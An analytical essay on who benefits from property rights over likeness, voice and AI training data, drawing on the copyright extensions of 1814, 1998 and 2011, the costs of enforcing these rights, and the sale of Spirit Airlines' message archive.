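# Who gains from new property rights over likeness, voice, style and training data

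## The rights in question and how to tell who gains from them

Property rights over likeness, voice, style and training data let their holders forbid others to copy a face, a voice, a way of working or a body of work, or charge them for permission. Copyright, the oldest of these rights, dates from the eighteenth century, and American law has protected people's names and pictures against unauthorised use since the late 1800s. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question of how far such rights should extend. AI models learn from huge amounts of text, images, sound and video, known as training data, much of which belongs to somebody. They can also produce digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Lawmakers have responded with bills to widen old rights or create new ones, and owners of books, music and films have sued AI companies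 to establish that training already requires their permission.

Supporters see these rights as protection for individuals. Sean Astin, president of SAG-AFTRA, which represents 160,000 American performers and media professionals, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Sean Astin*, "Every American deserves the right to own, as property, their voice and likeness." Astin argued that people who may never own anything else of value should at least own who they are. The Authors Guild holds that building AI out of books and articles without the author's consent, compensation or credit is inherently unfair. It also expects cheap machine-written text to flood the market and lower the value of human work. The Guild wants Congress to require permission and payment for training, and to create a further right to payment when people use an author's name or titles in their prompts.

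Cory Doctorow, a novelist and long-standing critic of copyright expansion, thinks artists who ask for a new right over AI training are making a mistake. In *IP can't save you from AI* (2026), a post on the blog Pluralistic, Doctorow compares giving artists more rights without more bargaining power to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies also take. A right gives artists something to bargain with, but they also need another buyer to turn to, and by Doctorow's count five publishers, four studios and three record labels now dominate their trades. Doctorow therefore predicts in *Supreme Court saves artists from AI* (2026) that standard contracts would require artists to sign over the new right. The companies would then license it to AI developers and keep the money. As evidence, Doctorow points to decades in which copyright expanded while artists' share of the industry's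 profits shrank. But those two trends may have separate causes, and they don't show what artists would have earned under weaker rights.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also uses the lunch-money comparison in *Copyright Kills Competition* (2026), and has applied the same point to people's likenesses as well as books. With other civil society groups, it wrote to the Senate opposing the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give everyone a federal right over replicas of their voice and face. The groups warned that people could hand control of that right to someone else for years just by accepting a website's terms of service or, if they work as film extras, by signing a form during a shoot.

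Hardly anyone in this debate defends copying a person against their will. The two sides disagree about what happens to the new right under a contract. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who has written a history of the right of publicity, takes a third position. She told Popp, in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* (2025), that people need control over their own likeness and that the law should forbid them to sell it, as it forbids them to sell their votes.

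### What each right covers

Copyright needs no application. As Doctorow explains, it exists from the moment a human being does something creative that leaves a physical record. It covers the particular expression but not facts, ideas or styles. A firm can spend a lot of money compiling a telephone directory and still have no copyright in the listings, so a rival may copy and sell them. Similarly, a painter owns the copyright in their paintings but not in their style. The United States also has fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, and much of the litigation over AI training is about whether training qualifies as fair use.

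Related rights are separate from copyright and belong to people who are not authors, mainly performers, record producers and broadcasters. In most of Europe, a session singer who wrote neither the words nor the tune has a related right in the recorded performance, and the record company has another in the recording. American law instead protects recordings under copyright.

The right of publicity lets people stop others from using their name, image or voice without permission. It is mostly a matter of state law. Rothman (2019), in *The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn*, counted at least thirty states that recognise it. They differ widely on who may sue and over what, though many let anyone sue, famous or not. More than forty states recognise an older right of privacy, which developed in the late 1800s to stop the unauthorised use of names and likenesses. By Rothman's account,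 it already gave both celebrities and private people most of the protection that lawyers now credit to the right of publicity. The main difference is that nobody could transfer the privacy right. Once courts began to treat the right of publicity as something like a copyright or a patent, a company could own it, and the person it was meant to protect could permanently lose control of it.

Under American and European law, no one generally owns data as such, so people don't own the facts of their lives or the records of what they bought and read. Copyright may cover a photograph or a long post, and privacy law may limit what a company does with other data, but neither gives people general ownership of their data. The European Union does give a limited right over a database to whoever invested in making it, but this is seldom the people listed in it.

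The sale of Spirit Airlines' records is a fair example of how this affects ordinary people. Spirit, a low-cost American carrier, shut down in May 2026, and its bankruptcy estate auctioned an archive of roughly 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Google won with a bid of $10 million against $7.5 million from Mercor, an AI recruiting company, as Hong (2026) reported in *'Adding insult to injury'*. The flight attendants' union objected on grounds of confidentiality and won substantial concessions, but it did not claim that its members owned the messages or deserved part of the price. According to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026), Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records and identity documents, to accept an independent assessor chosen in collaboration with the union, and to make no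 attempt to re-identify anyone. The judge approved the sale on 17 November 2026. The money goes to the estate, so flight attendants get nothing for having written the messages, though those with unpaid holiday and sick pay may receive some of it as creditors.

### How a right moves from a person to a company

An assignment transfers the right itself, and academic authors often sign one. The Authors Guild's *AI Licensing for Authors* concedes that an academic author whose contract gives the publisher the entire copyright has no legal say over a later deal with an AI company, though the Guild thinks this is unfair. A licence gives permission and leaves the right with its owner. Trade publishing contracts are licences to publish, so the Guild maintains that authors with ordinary trade contracts still hold the AI training rights in their books. Some publishers disagree and point to clauses on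 "other electronic" rights. A licence can also have nearly the same effect as an assignment. An author who has granted an exclusive, worldwide, permanent licence for every use still owns the copyright but has nothing left to sell.

American law treats an employer as the author, from the start, of work that employees make for it. Doctorow blames this rule for the position of Spirit's staff, because he reads it as giving the airline ownership of their emails. That is surely right for work memos, but a message to a colleague about a divorce is harder to call part of anyone's job, and the union argued from confidentiality anyway. The rule has another effect that matters more to musicians and writers. US law lets authors who signed away a copyright take it back after 35 years, even if the contract was permanent, but employees cannot do this for work whose copyright they never owned.

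Websites can get permission from large numbers of users through their terms of service. Rothman told Popp that the terms of services such as X and Instagram include a non-exclusive licence to use people's uploads in any way the company wants, which could extend to building a digital replica of the user. The user still holds the right and can sue a stranger over a fake, but has already given the platform permission. Rothman worries particularly about young athletes, who can now sell the use of their names. Recruitment starts in middle school, and a parent could permanently sign over a child's name, voice and likeness to an agent for what looks like a lot of money.

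### Four groups and four questions

In these debates, the word "creators" covers people with very different stakes. The public means everyone who does not earn a living from their works or their fame, such as teachers, flight attendants and people who post holiday pictures. Working creators are writers, musicians, actors and artists who earn money from their work but own no large catalogue and have little bargaining power. Even proposals meant to help authors can treat these two groups differently. The collective licence that the Authors Guild has designed for AI training would pay only "professional" writers for books and articles, and the Guild says it would not cover everybody's social media posts.

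Large rights holders are the publishers, record labels, studios, platforms, estates and stars that own many rights or very valuable ones. Large AI developers are the companies with enough money to train leading models and to pay for licences and settlements. Critics often say that new rights favour "incumbents", a word that covers both groups, even though they are frequently in court against each other. A costly licence for training data is income to a record label and an expense to an AI developer, though the developer may accept the expense if it keeps smaller competitors out. The two groups agree on other questions, such as the NO FAKES Act. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the record labels' trade association, RIAA, lists labour unions and AI developers among the bill's supporters, and Gadget Review's *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on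 AI Fakes* names OpenAI, YouTube and IBM alongside the film studios' association. A list of backers therefore shows little about who will gain, since a union and a technology company can want the same statute for different reasons.

Four questions are more useful, and they apply equally to a statute from 1814 and a data sale from last month.

1. Who holds the right once people have signed their contracts? The statute may give it to every individual and the standard form may take it away again.
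2. Who can afford to enforce it? A right that its holder cannot afford to defend is worth little to that holder, and a company may buy it cheaply for that reason.
3. What is the pass-through share, meaning the part of the money a right earns that reaches the person whose work or identity it covers? For AI licences on books, the Authors Guild considers 75 to 85 percent fair and reports that some academic presses offer 25. On a $1,000 licence that is the difference between at least $750 for the author and $250.
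4. Who can afford to buy permission? At $10 million for one airline's correspondence, the bidders are few. Universities, small firms and hobbyists who want to train a model drop out early.

Each of these answers needs to be compared with what would happen if the right did not exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that labels collected $100 million a year for AI training and passed $20 million on to musicians. The labels would gain most, but the musicians would still be $20 million a year better off than if developers had trained on the same songs for free, unless the right also lowered their other earnings. Doctorow would reply that the licensed models will then replace the musicians. That may be true, but unlicensed models could replace them too. The comparison must also include the public, as audience and as users, who may lose if the price of permission closes an archive or a search engine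 and may gain if the right keeps fakes out of circulation.

### When suing pays

The second question has a simple arithmetic core. A lawsuit is worth bringing for the money only if

chance of winning × damages > cost of suing.

The lawyers' association AIPLA (2012) described the same weighing in its comments on small copyright claims. Owners consider how much they could recover, how likely they are to win, and the cost and time of going to court. They also consider how badly they need a court order. This matters here because a person in a humiliating video may care more about having it removed than about money, and would pay something for its removal. The condition describes the claim as an investment, which is how most lawyers have to look at it.

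The table compares a star whose voice is used in an unauthorised advertisement with a teacher whose pupils have made a mocking AI video. Popp asked Rothman about a case almost identical to the teacher's, and Rothman thought Pennsylvania law might well give the teacher a claim even though the pupils made no money from the video. Both claimants in the table have a 60 percent chance of winning, but all the figures are invented.

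| Claim | Damages | Expected recovery | Cost of suing | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, ordinary damages | $2,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Teacher, ordinary damages | $5,000 | $3,000 | $50,000 | −$47,000 |
| Teacher, fixed sum of $30,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 | $50,000 | −$32,000 |
| Teacher, fixed sum of $150,000 | $150,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 | +$40,000 |
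| Teacher, ordinary damages, loser repays the winner's costs | $5,000 | $33,000 | $50,000 | −$17,000 |
| 1,000 people suing together for $5,000 each | $5,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

The law treats the star and the teacher alike, and they have the same chance of winning, but the teacher would lose money even if certain to win. A lawyer working for a share of the winnings wouldn't solve the problem, because the lawyer would then bear the $50,000 cost and would also expect to lose money. If anything, that invented cost is too low. Scientific American's *Why are copyright lawsuits ridiculously big?* quotes an older estimate, from a US Copyright Office report, that the median cost of taking a copyright case with less than $1 million at stake through appeal was $350,000.

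Statutory damages, a sum fixed by law and owed without proof of loss, raise the second term. For copyright, *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* sets them at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The table uses $30,000 and $150,000, and the teacher's suit is worthwhile only at $150,000. Another section of the U.S. Code generally withholds both statutory damages and legal fees unless the owner registered the work in time. Studios register routinely, but amateur photographers have usually never heard of the requirement. Many likeness laws provide no statutory damages, Rothman told Popp, and those that do may not set them high enough.

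High fixed sums can also harm members of the public, who are far more likely to be threatened with such a claim than to make one. A studio that threatens a teenager with $150,000 over one film may get a settlement even if its case is weak, because a defence costs more than settling.

Recovery of legal fees lowers the expected cost of suing. If the loser repays the winner's costs, the condition becomes chance × (damages + cost) > cost, and the teacher with $5,000 at stake now needs a chance of winning above 91 percent. So the rule helps small claimants whose cases are nearly certain and does little for the rest. In US copyright cases, the court may award fees to whichever side wins, so a teacher who sues also risks having to pay the other side's lawyer.

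A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many with the same complaint, spreads the cost of one lawsuit over all the claims. It suits a thousand authors whose books a company copied in the same way, but not a thousand teachers in a thousand different videos, because a court would have to look at each video separately. When a class claims statutory damages, the total can be very large, as it was in the authors' settlement with the AI developer Anthropic over pirated books. A class action can also pay its lawyers and send its members no money. Atkins (2026), in *Google Ad Privacy Deal OK'd, But $128M Fee Bid Cut To $22M*, reported that a judge approved a settlement over the alleged sale of users' personal data in advertising auctions that gave the lawyers $21.8 million in fees and the users no money.

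Congress has also tried to lower the cost of enforcement directly. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that opened in June 2022, caps damages at $30,000, or $5,000 for its simplest cases. Its *CCB Statistics and FAQs April 2026* (2026) reports 1,920 claims by March 2026, two thirds of them from individuals without a lawyer. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) says these people could not practically have enforced their rights in federal court. Webb, in *Small Claims, Big Problems*, found that most cases were dismissed before anyone considered the merits, usually for procedural defects. The R Street Institute, a think tank that has suggested abolishing the Board if this continues, put total payouts over two years at about $75,000, against a budget of some $5.4 million. The payout figure probably omits private settlements, which the Copyright Office counts among the Board's successes.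 The Board hears only copyright disputes, so a teacher complaining about the use of their face would have to go to an ordinary court.

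## Longer copyright for books: Britain in 1814 and the United States in 1998

Parliament in 1814 and Congress in 1998 lengthened copyright for books already on sale and for books not yet written. Economists have since collected data on the prices, sales and payments that followed, so there is some evidence about who gained.

| Law | Whose work | Term before | Term after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1814 | Author who died within 14 years of publication | 14 years | 28 years |
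| Britain, 1814 | Author who lived longer than that | 28 years | 28 years or the rest of the author's life, whichever was longer |
| United States, 1998 | Individual author | Life plus 50 years | Life plus 70 years |
| United States, 1998 | Work made for an employer | 75 years | 95 years |

The 1998 Act lengthened the copyright term for older American books from 75 to 95 years after publication. If its owner had renewed the copyright when the first 28 years ran out, a novel from 1923 would have entered the public domain, where anyone may copy and sell it, at the end of 1998. The Act delayed that until the end of 2018.

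### Who asked for the longer terms

The British extension was close to an accident, as Li, MacGarvie and Moser recount in *Dead Poet's Property* (2015). The law began as a dispute over library copies. Publishers had to give free copies of new books to the main research libraries, but many stopped after a court decision in 1798 cast doubt on this duty. A barrister who searched the Cambridge University library for 391 books published in a single year found only 22. Parliament set out to restore the duty, over the publishers' objections. Eleven days before the bill passed, a member of parliament who was also a writer intervened, and the next draft protected books for the rest of their authors' lives. The uniform term of 28 years followed a week later with hardly any discussion.

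The publishers who stood to benefit from the longer term showed little gratitude for it. In 1818 Owen Rees of Longman, one of the largest firms, told a parliamentary committee that the firm would rather give up the extra 14 years than keep delivering eleven free copies of every book. Rees was lobbying against the free copies, so he had a strong reason to play down what publishers had received in return. Still, it is hard to find anyone who campaigned for the longer term.

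In 1998 the owners of old works asked for longer copyright. *Dead poets' property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) reports that Disney lobbied hard for the Act. The copyright in "Steamboat Willie", an early Mickey Mouse film, would otherwise have expired in 2003. The researchers' slides, also titled *Dead Poets' Property*, quote the official justification that an extension would "enhance the long-term volume, vitality and accessibility of the public domain", but the Act stopped books from entering the public domain for 20 years. Lawmakers also thought it unfair to give new works a longer term than old ones.

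### What twenty more years are worth

Eric Eldred published books on the internet once their copyright had expired, and the 1998 Act delayed the expiry for works from the 1920s that he had planned to add. He challenged the Act in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, which went to the Supreme Court. Seventeen economists filed a brief on his side, including five Nobel laureates and people as far apart politically as Kenneth Arrow and Milton Friedman. Their brief, *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002), argued that the extra years gave new authors almost no reason to write more.

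Their argument depends on the fact that distant money is worth little today. At an interest rate of 7 percent, a dollar due in one year is worth about 93 cents now, and a dollar due in 80 years is worth less than half a cent. If a book earns one dollar a year for n years and the interest rate is r, the present value of all its royalties is

PV(n) = (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r.

Suppose an author publishes a book and lives for another 30 years. Under the old law the book earns royalties for 80 years, and PV(80) is 14.22. Under the new law it earns them for 100 years, and PV(100) is 14.27. The extension adds about 0.05, or 0.33 percent. For a book that earns $1,000 a year, that is worth about $47 to the author on the day of publication.

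The result is very different for an old book with one year of copyright left. Its remaining royalties are worth PV(1), or 0.93. The Act turns one year into 21, and PV(21) is 10.84. If this book also earns $1,000 a year, its owner gains about $9,900, some 210 times what the new author gains from the same law. The choice of interest rate matters less than one might expect:

| Interest rate | Gain to a new author (80 to 100 years) | Value of an old book with one year left, before and after |
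|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.28% | 0.95 to 12.82 years of royalties |
| 7% | 0.33% | 0.93 to 10.84 years of royalties |
| 10% | 0.04% | 0.91 to 8.65 years of royalties |

If anything, the assumption of constant royalties overstates the extension's value to new authors, since most books stop selling long before year 80. Before the extension, Congress had already given authors nearly all the encouragement that a longer term could provide. The economists also calculated that a copyright lasting forever would be worth only 0.12 percent more to a new author than one lasting 100 years.

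Extending old copyrights hurts readers straight away. Some who would have bought a cheap edition won't pay the owner's price, and at a 7 percent discount rate, a loss today counts 224 times as much as the same loss in 80 years. Working creators may lose too, because many of them reuse old material. Documentary makers need permission from the owner of each piece of old footage they use, and the owner of a very old work may be impossible to find.

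In *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (2004) thought the economists' brief had made the case look too simple. The brief had pointed out that few old copyrights keep any commercial value. But most books never had much value, so their disappearance is weak evidence about the successful ones. Liebowitz and Margolis followed 236 books from the 1920s and found that 41 percent were in print 58 years later, as were 54 percent of the bestsellers. Since bestsellers bring in most of the money in publishing, much of the industry's income comes from books that may go on selling for decades.

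This is a good correction, but it doesn't show that the Act gave new authors much more incentive to write. The figure of 0.33 percent already assumes that a book sells as well in its hundredth year as in its first, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the change in expected revenue may be small. Their finding better explains why the owners of old books that still sell wanted the Act. Dr. Seuss Enterprises filed a brief supporting it, together with the owners of the copyrights in *Charlotte's Web* and the *Madeline* books.

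A more serious objection is that many people may be almost willing to write a book. If so, a tiny rise in income could lead many of them to write one. Readers would enjoy the extra books at once, while the cost of the longer term on those books would fall many decades later. This argument is logically sound, but for a 0.33 percent rise in income to produce even 1 percent more books, each extra percent of income would have to produce 3 percent more books. Liebowitz and Margolis offer no evidence that it does, and argue that nobody had the data to settle the question either way.

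They agree with the brief that a longer term on existing works cannot create any of those works, but they defend it by arguing that a valuable character needs an owner to look after it. The 2000 film of *The Grinch* cost over $125 million, and a studio might not risk that much if the Grinch could appear in cigarette advertisements just before the release. The economists had partly anticipated this argument by noting that trademarks already protect investment in a brand. The concern also applies to only a few famous characters, while the Act extended the term for all works still under copyright. Of 10,027 American books published in 1930, only 174 were still in print in 2001, according to a count cited by Li and colleagues.

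The Supreme Court rejected Eldred's claims and the Act stood.

### Prices and writers' pay after 1814

The British law allows a better test of how longer copyright affects prices, because its effect depended on whether the author was alive. Books whose authors had died soon after publication gained 14 years of copyright. Books by living authors usually gained almost nothing, because the old term already covered 28 years, about as long as the average author could expect to live after publishing a book at 42. Li and colleagues therefore compared the change in price after 1814 for books by dead authors with the change for books by living ones. Other influences on price, such as cheaper paper or growing demand for books, should have affected both groups.

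Li and colleagues collected the prices of 1,072 editions published between 1790 and 1840, of which 902 were of books no more than 14 years old. Among these newer books, the average price of those by dead authors rose from 17.69 shillings before the Act to 37.56 afterwards, while the average for living authors fell from 17.58 to 16.85. A working man earned around nine shillings a week. After adjusting for differences between authors and for the age of each book, they estimated in their 2015 draft that the longer term raised prices by 147 percent. They lowered that estimate to roughly 50 percent in the published article.

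The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the revision was so large and the draft had only 45 editions by dead authors in the relevant group. The direction of the effect is easier to believe. If readers had developed a taste for dead authors, prices should also have risen for books whose authors had died between 14 and 28 years after publication. Those books already had 28 years of protection, so they gained nothing from the Act. The draft found no significant rise in their prices, though it had only 68 editions in this group.

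Longer protection raised prices by letting publishers sell first to wealthy buyers and commercial lending libraries, and bring out cheaper editions years later. Thomas Moore's poem *Lalla Rookh* cost 42 shillings in 1817, 14 shillings until 1827 and 5 shillings after 1829. When its copyright expired in 1859, two rival publishers offered it for a shilling and a half. Poorer readers could eventually buy the book, but every extra year of copyright could mean another year of waiting. Liebowitz (2023), in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?*, doubts that we can learn much about a modern market from one in which lending libraries were the main customers.

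Writers' pay is harder to trace because publishers rarely let anyone see their accounts. MacGarvie and Moser (2015), in *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, found ledgers and letters that record what eleven British publishers paid for 207 works of fiction between 1800 and 1829. The table gives the median payment per title, in pounds at 1800 prices.

| Payment for the median title | 1800–1814 | 1815–1829 |
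|---|---|---|
| All titles | £84 | £166 |
| All titles except Walter Scott's | £83 | £132 |
| Lump sums | £112 | £362 |
| Lump sums except Scott's | £111 | £305 |
| Profit-sharing only | £48 | £46 |

Writers as a group earned more after 1814, even excluding Scott, whose 15 later novels brought in an average of more than £2,500 each. Most of the increase went to writers who sold their copyright outright for a lump sum. The median payment did not rise for writers who shared the profits with their publisher, nearly always equally. Publishers seem to have reserved lump sums for books they expected to sell well. In 1827 Longman told the novelist Anna Bray that her previous book had not sold well enough to justify buying the copyright of the next one, but that it would gladly publish the new book on shared profits, an arrangement that earned her about £15.

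MacGarvie and Moser say they cannot establish that the Act caused the increase, and there are good reasons for doubt. The new rules covered every living author at once, which leaves no comparison group. In the years after 1814, Scott also outsold all the other novelists of the time combined and perhaps drew new readers to fiction. Finally, lump sums roughly tripled, but even doubling the term from 14 years to 28 adds only 39 percent to the present value of constant royalties at 7 percent interest, and most living writers could expect far less than a doubled term.

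The payments to young writers do fit the copyright explanation. Young writers had the most to gain from protection for life, and the average lump sum for authors under 30 rose from £85 to £427, although that comparison rests on ten titles. Some writers probably shared in the gain from longer copyright, most likely those whose books publishers were keen to buy. The ledgers do not show how much more the publishers earned from the longer term, so the writers' share of the gain is unknown.

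### American readers after 1998

Most writers of books from the 1920s were dead by 1998, so the gains from the American extension went to heirs and companies. Researchers disagree mainly about whether readers lost anything and, if so, how much.

Paul Heald, a law professor, drew a random sample of new editions of fiction for sale on Amazon. The final sample contained 2,266 titles, according to *Heald (2014a)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, a database of copyright research. Heald found far more new editions of books from the 1880s than from the 1980s, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell, even though older books usually lose value and so should be scarcer. Books from roughly 1930 to 1990 had largely vanished, while those from before 1923, which were all in the public domain, were plentiful. The gap looks larger after adjusting for how many books each decade produced. *The Hole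 in Our Collective Memory*, on downes.ca, reports that Heald used a catalogue of 72,000 libraries to estimate that publishers brought out eight times as many books in the 1980s as in the 1880s, yet Amazon had about as many titles from each decade.

*Don't Blame Disposability on Copyright*, a post on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, objects that a public-domain classic may have dozens of editions, each with its own chance of landing in a random sample. The 1980s also produced a lot of fiction that nobody expected to last. Both points could shrink the gap. Edition counts also include some editions that exist only as listings, because print-on-demand firms can offer an old book without printing a copy until someone orders it. Liebowitz looked up 774 listed editions of former bestsellers and found that 311 had sold no copies in 13 years through the retailers in the data. Readers can presumably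 still order these books, so the listings aren't worthless, but counting them overstates how active the public domain is.

In *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing* (2019), the economist Imke Reimers estimated readers' losses and owners' gains from the 1998 extension. Reimers compared 249 American bestsellers from 1910 to 1936. Anyone could reprint those from before 1923, while the 1998 Act had kept the later ones under copyright. By 2013 the copyrighted titles had 26 fewer editions on average, and public-domain books were roughly 27 percent cheaper, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books* (2019). Reimers used these data to model how readers choose among books and how publishers decide whether to issue an edition, then simulated the market without copyright on the later titles. In the simulation, readers lost significantly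 more from the extension than owners gained.

The loss was modest in absolute terms. Shortening copyright by a year would benefit readers by a couple of million dollars annually, mostly because forgotten books with no traceable owner would come back into print. For blockbusters such as *All Quiet on the Western Front*, however, Reimers found that the owners gained more from copyright than readers lost.

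Liebowitz disputes this whole account. He compared bestsellers from 1895 to 1950 using sales figures from a large panel of American retailers, and found that in 2004 the average copyrighted title sold 8,799 copies and the average public-domain title sold 2,320. Liebowitz's explanation is that a publisher with exclusive rights has a reason to promote an old novel and get it into bookshops, whereas a publisher of a public-domain novel would also be paying to advertise its rivals' editions. If that is right, some readers benefit from copyright even at a higher price.

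But the copyrighted books were also newer, and a few titles account for most of the sales. When Liebowitz compared only books published close to 1923, copyrighted titles had higher average sales only if the range was wide enough to include a big seller from the late 1920s. The advantage for copyrighted titles was more consistent in comparisons that give less weight to the biggest sellers. The figures also leave out e-books and free downloads, which mattered little in 2004 but became much more important later.

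A later comment on Reimers's article, also called *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, argues that her data undercounted sales of the most popular titles and overstated free downloads. With its corrected figures in the same model, copyright on these old bestsellers raised welfare instead of lowering it, and among new copies alone the difference in price was small and statistically insignificant. The balance between owners and readers for famous old books remains unsettled. Both sides used data on bestsellers, which are weak evidence about the thousands of obscure books whose copyrights the Act also extended. The owners of those books earned nothing from the extra years, so no gain offset even a small loss to readers.

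### When the use is new

Rights over AI training resemble the 1998 extension in that they can pay owners for books already written, which is too late to encourage anyone to write them. An owner who sells training rights in a catalogue from the 1950s receives a windfall, as Disney did from the extension. The European Union's 2011 extension of the term for recorded music also covered existing work.

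The economists' argument doesn't apply to new books, because it depends on an 80-year delay before payment and AI developers pay now. If a developer paid a training fee equal to one year's royalties at the end of a new book's first year, the fee would add 6.6 percent to the book's value at 7 percent interest, about 20 times as much as the 1998 Act added. A training right could therefore influence whether people write, though it would do little if most fees came to a few dollars a book. The fee may not be a windfall for older books either. If machine-written novels take sales from a living author's backlist, the fee replaces some of the lost income. In 1998, by contrast, owners asked for more years of an income they were already receiving.

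The evidence from 1814 also suggests which authors would gain from a new right. Authors who had sold their copyright for a lump sum had no claim on later profits, so only those with a book still to sell could bargain over the longer term. Likewise, authors today can't sell training rights that an old contract already gave to their publisher. Among authors who still hold those rights, the few whose books several buyers want will probably get the best prices. Some bills would let rights over a person's voice and face last for decades after death. Such rights are closer to the American extension of 1998, because the years after death are worth very little to the person while alive but may be worth a great deal to whoever owns the right later.

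## Longer copyright for recorded music: the European Union in 2011

In September 2011 the European Union (EU) lengthened the rights in recorded music from 50 years after release to 70. Like the American extension of 1998, the change covered existing recordings, but its supporters defended it mainly as help for ageing musicians. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Legal and Economic Situation of Performers* (2008) argued that many musicians start recording in their early twenties, so a 50-year term runs out in their seventies. The Commission was especially concerned about session musicians, whom labels hire to play on other people's records. It said that thousands of them had been at their peak in the late 1950s and 1960s, and that broadcast payments were often the only income left from their careers.

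Record companies had their own reasons to want a longer term. EMI's Beatles recordings were due to start losing protection in 2013, as the trade news service CMU noted in *European Union extends sound recording copyright term* (2011), but the argument about session musicians is what persuaded British ministers. The Commission had proposed 95 years, which the European Parliament cut to 70. Eight governments still voted against the law. In a declaration reproduced in a post from Bournemouth University (2011), Sweden accepted that there were good reasons to help struggling musicians but denied that a longer term would mainly benefit them.

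### What a recording contract leaves the musician

European performers first hold a related right in their recorded performance, which lets them stop others from copying, selling or sharing it online. A recording contract normally transfers this right to the label. Featured artists usually get royalties in return, while session musicians get a flat fee. A guitarist who took a flat fee in 1965 has no claim on later sales, so a longer term by itself gives the label 20 more years of sales without giving the guitarist a share.

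Performers keep the right to payment when someone broadcasts their recording or plays it in public, and in most EU countries they also receive compensation for private copying. The European Commission stressed this in its *Commission services non-paper on a Joint Academic Statement* (2008), a reply to 50 academics who had attacked the plan. Broadcasts and public performance brought in 57 percent of the money that performers' collecting societies handled, and the labels had no claim on the performers' share.

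A longer term keeps this income going for older musicians but doesn't increase the total. Broadcasters pay a share of their turnover however many recordings are still protected, and the Commission agreed that the pie would have to be "sliced more thinly". Younger musicians therefore get less so that older musicians, and the heirs of dead ones, can go on being paid. Similarly, after Sweden extended composers' copyright by 20 years, the share of performing royalties going to dead composers rose from 2.4 percent in 1995 to 14.1 percent in 2006, according to a statement by four academic centres that Kemppinen (2008), one of its signatories, republished.

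### Three safeguards

Any extra income for performers had to come from sales, which the labels controlled. Directive 2011/77/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council (2011) therefore attached three conditions to the extra 20 years of protection.

The first is a fund for musicians who took a flat fee. Each year the label must set aside 20 percent of its gross revenue from selling a recording or making it available online, so it cannot reduce the payment by claiming high costs. Musicians cannot sign the payment away, and only a collecting society may administer it.

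The "clean slate" rule applies to artists who are paid royalties. Labels commonly pay an advance and then keep the artist's royalties until they have recovered the advance and other costs. The Commission estimated that only one release in eight earned enough to pay the artist anything beyond the advance. From the fifty-first year, the label must pay the royalty in full, even if it has not recovered those amounts.

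Suppose a 1965 recording earns £1,000 in sales and streaming in 2026. The singer has a 10 percent royalty but never paid off the advance, and four session players took flat fees. Without the safeguards, the label would keep all £1,000. With them, the label owes £100 to the singer and £200 to the session players, or £50 each if they share equally. It still keeps £700, because neither safeguard changes the royalty rate.

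Under the third condition, "use it or lose it", performers can end their contract if, after 50 years, the label no longer offers the recording in sufficient quantity. The performers then get their rights back, and the label's own right in the recording expires. As with the fund, performers cannot sign this protection away.

### Two forecasts of who would gain

The Commission estimated that extending copyright to 95 years would bring an average performer between €46 and €737 a year, and that the fund would raise this to between €130 and €2,065. It started from an unpublished report that PricewaterhouseCoopers wrote for the British record industry. The Commission multiplied the British figures by 3.5 to cover the whole EU, assigned performers 10 percent of the extra revenue and added the fund. The range is wide because the low estimate assumes that labels would lose no sales to rival reissues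 once protection ended, while the high estimate assumes they would lose all of them.

By this method, performers would receive a total of €3.2 million to €50.6 million over the first ten years. Dividing those sums by the 24,500 performers whom the Commission expected to benefit gives €130 to €2,065 each over ten years. The Commission wrongly presented these amounts as annual payments. Spread evenly, they come to €13 to €207 a year. Parliament's cut from 95 years to 70 does not affect this part of the forecast, because a recording gets its first ten extra years under either term.

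The four academic centres used the same data to work out who would get each €100 of extra revenue. Performers would get €10 in royalties, leaving €90 for the labels. A fifth of that, €18, would go into the fund for performers, so labels would keep €72 and performers would get €28 in total. The centres then assumed that the best-paid 20 percent of performers would receive 85 percent of the performers' money, roughly as they did with ordinary royalties. That would leave about €4 for the other 80 percent. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, made a similar calculation in *Performers likely to get as little as 50¢ a year*, with an even larger share for the top fifth.

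| Forecast | Who receives the money | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, as published | Average performer | €130 to €2,065 a year |
| Commission, converted to a yearly sum | Average performer | €13 to €207 a year |
| Four academic centres | Lower-earning 80% of performers | €4 to €58 a year |
| Open Rights Group | Lower-earning 80% of performers | €0.50 to €26.79 a year |

The figure of 4 percent understates the session musicians' share. The centres found the Commission's plans for the fund unclear, so they divided it in the same proportions as ordinary royalties. But the Directive reserves the fund for musicians who took a flat fee, which excludes stars on royalty contracts. If the flat-fee musicians get the whole €18, their share is 18 percent, with 72 percent going to labels and 10 percent to artists on royalties. When the law passed in 2011, critics were still saying that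 only 4 percent would reach the musicians it was meant for. They had a better case on behalf of little-known singers with royalty contracts, who get nothing from the fund.

The estimate that labels would keep 72 percent is more reliable. It assumes an average royalty of 10 percent, the middle of the 5 to 15 percent range given in a Cambridge University review of the evidence. Across that range, the labels would keep between 68 and 76 percent.

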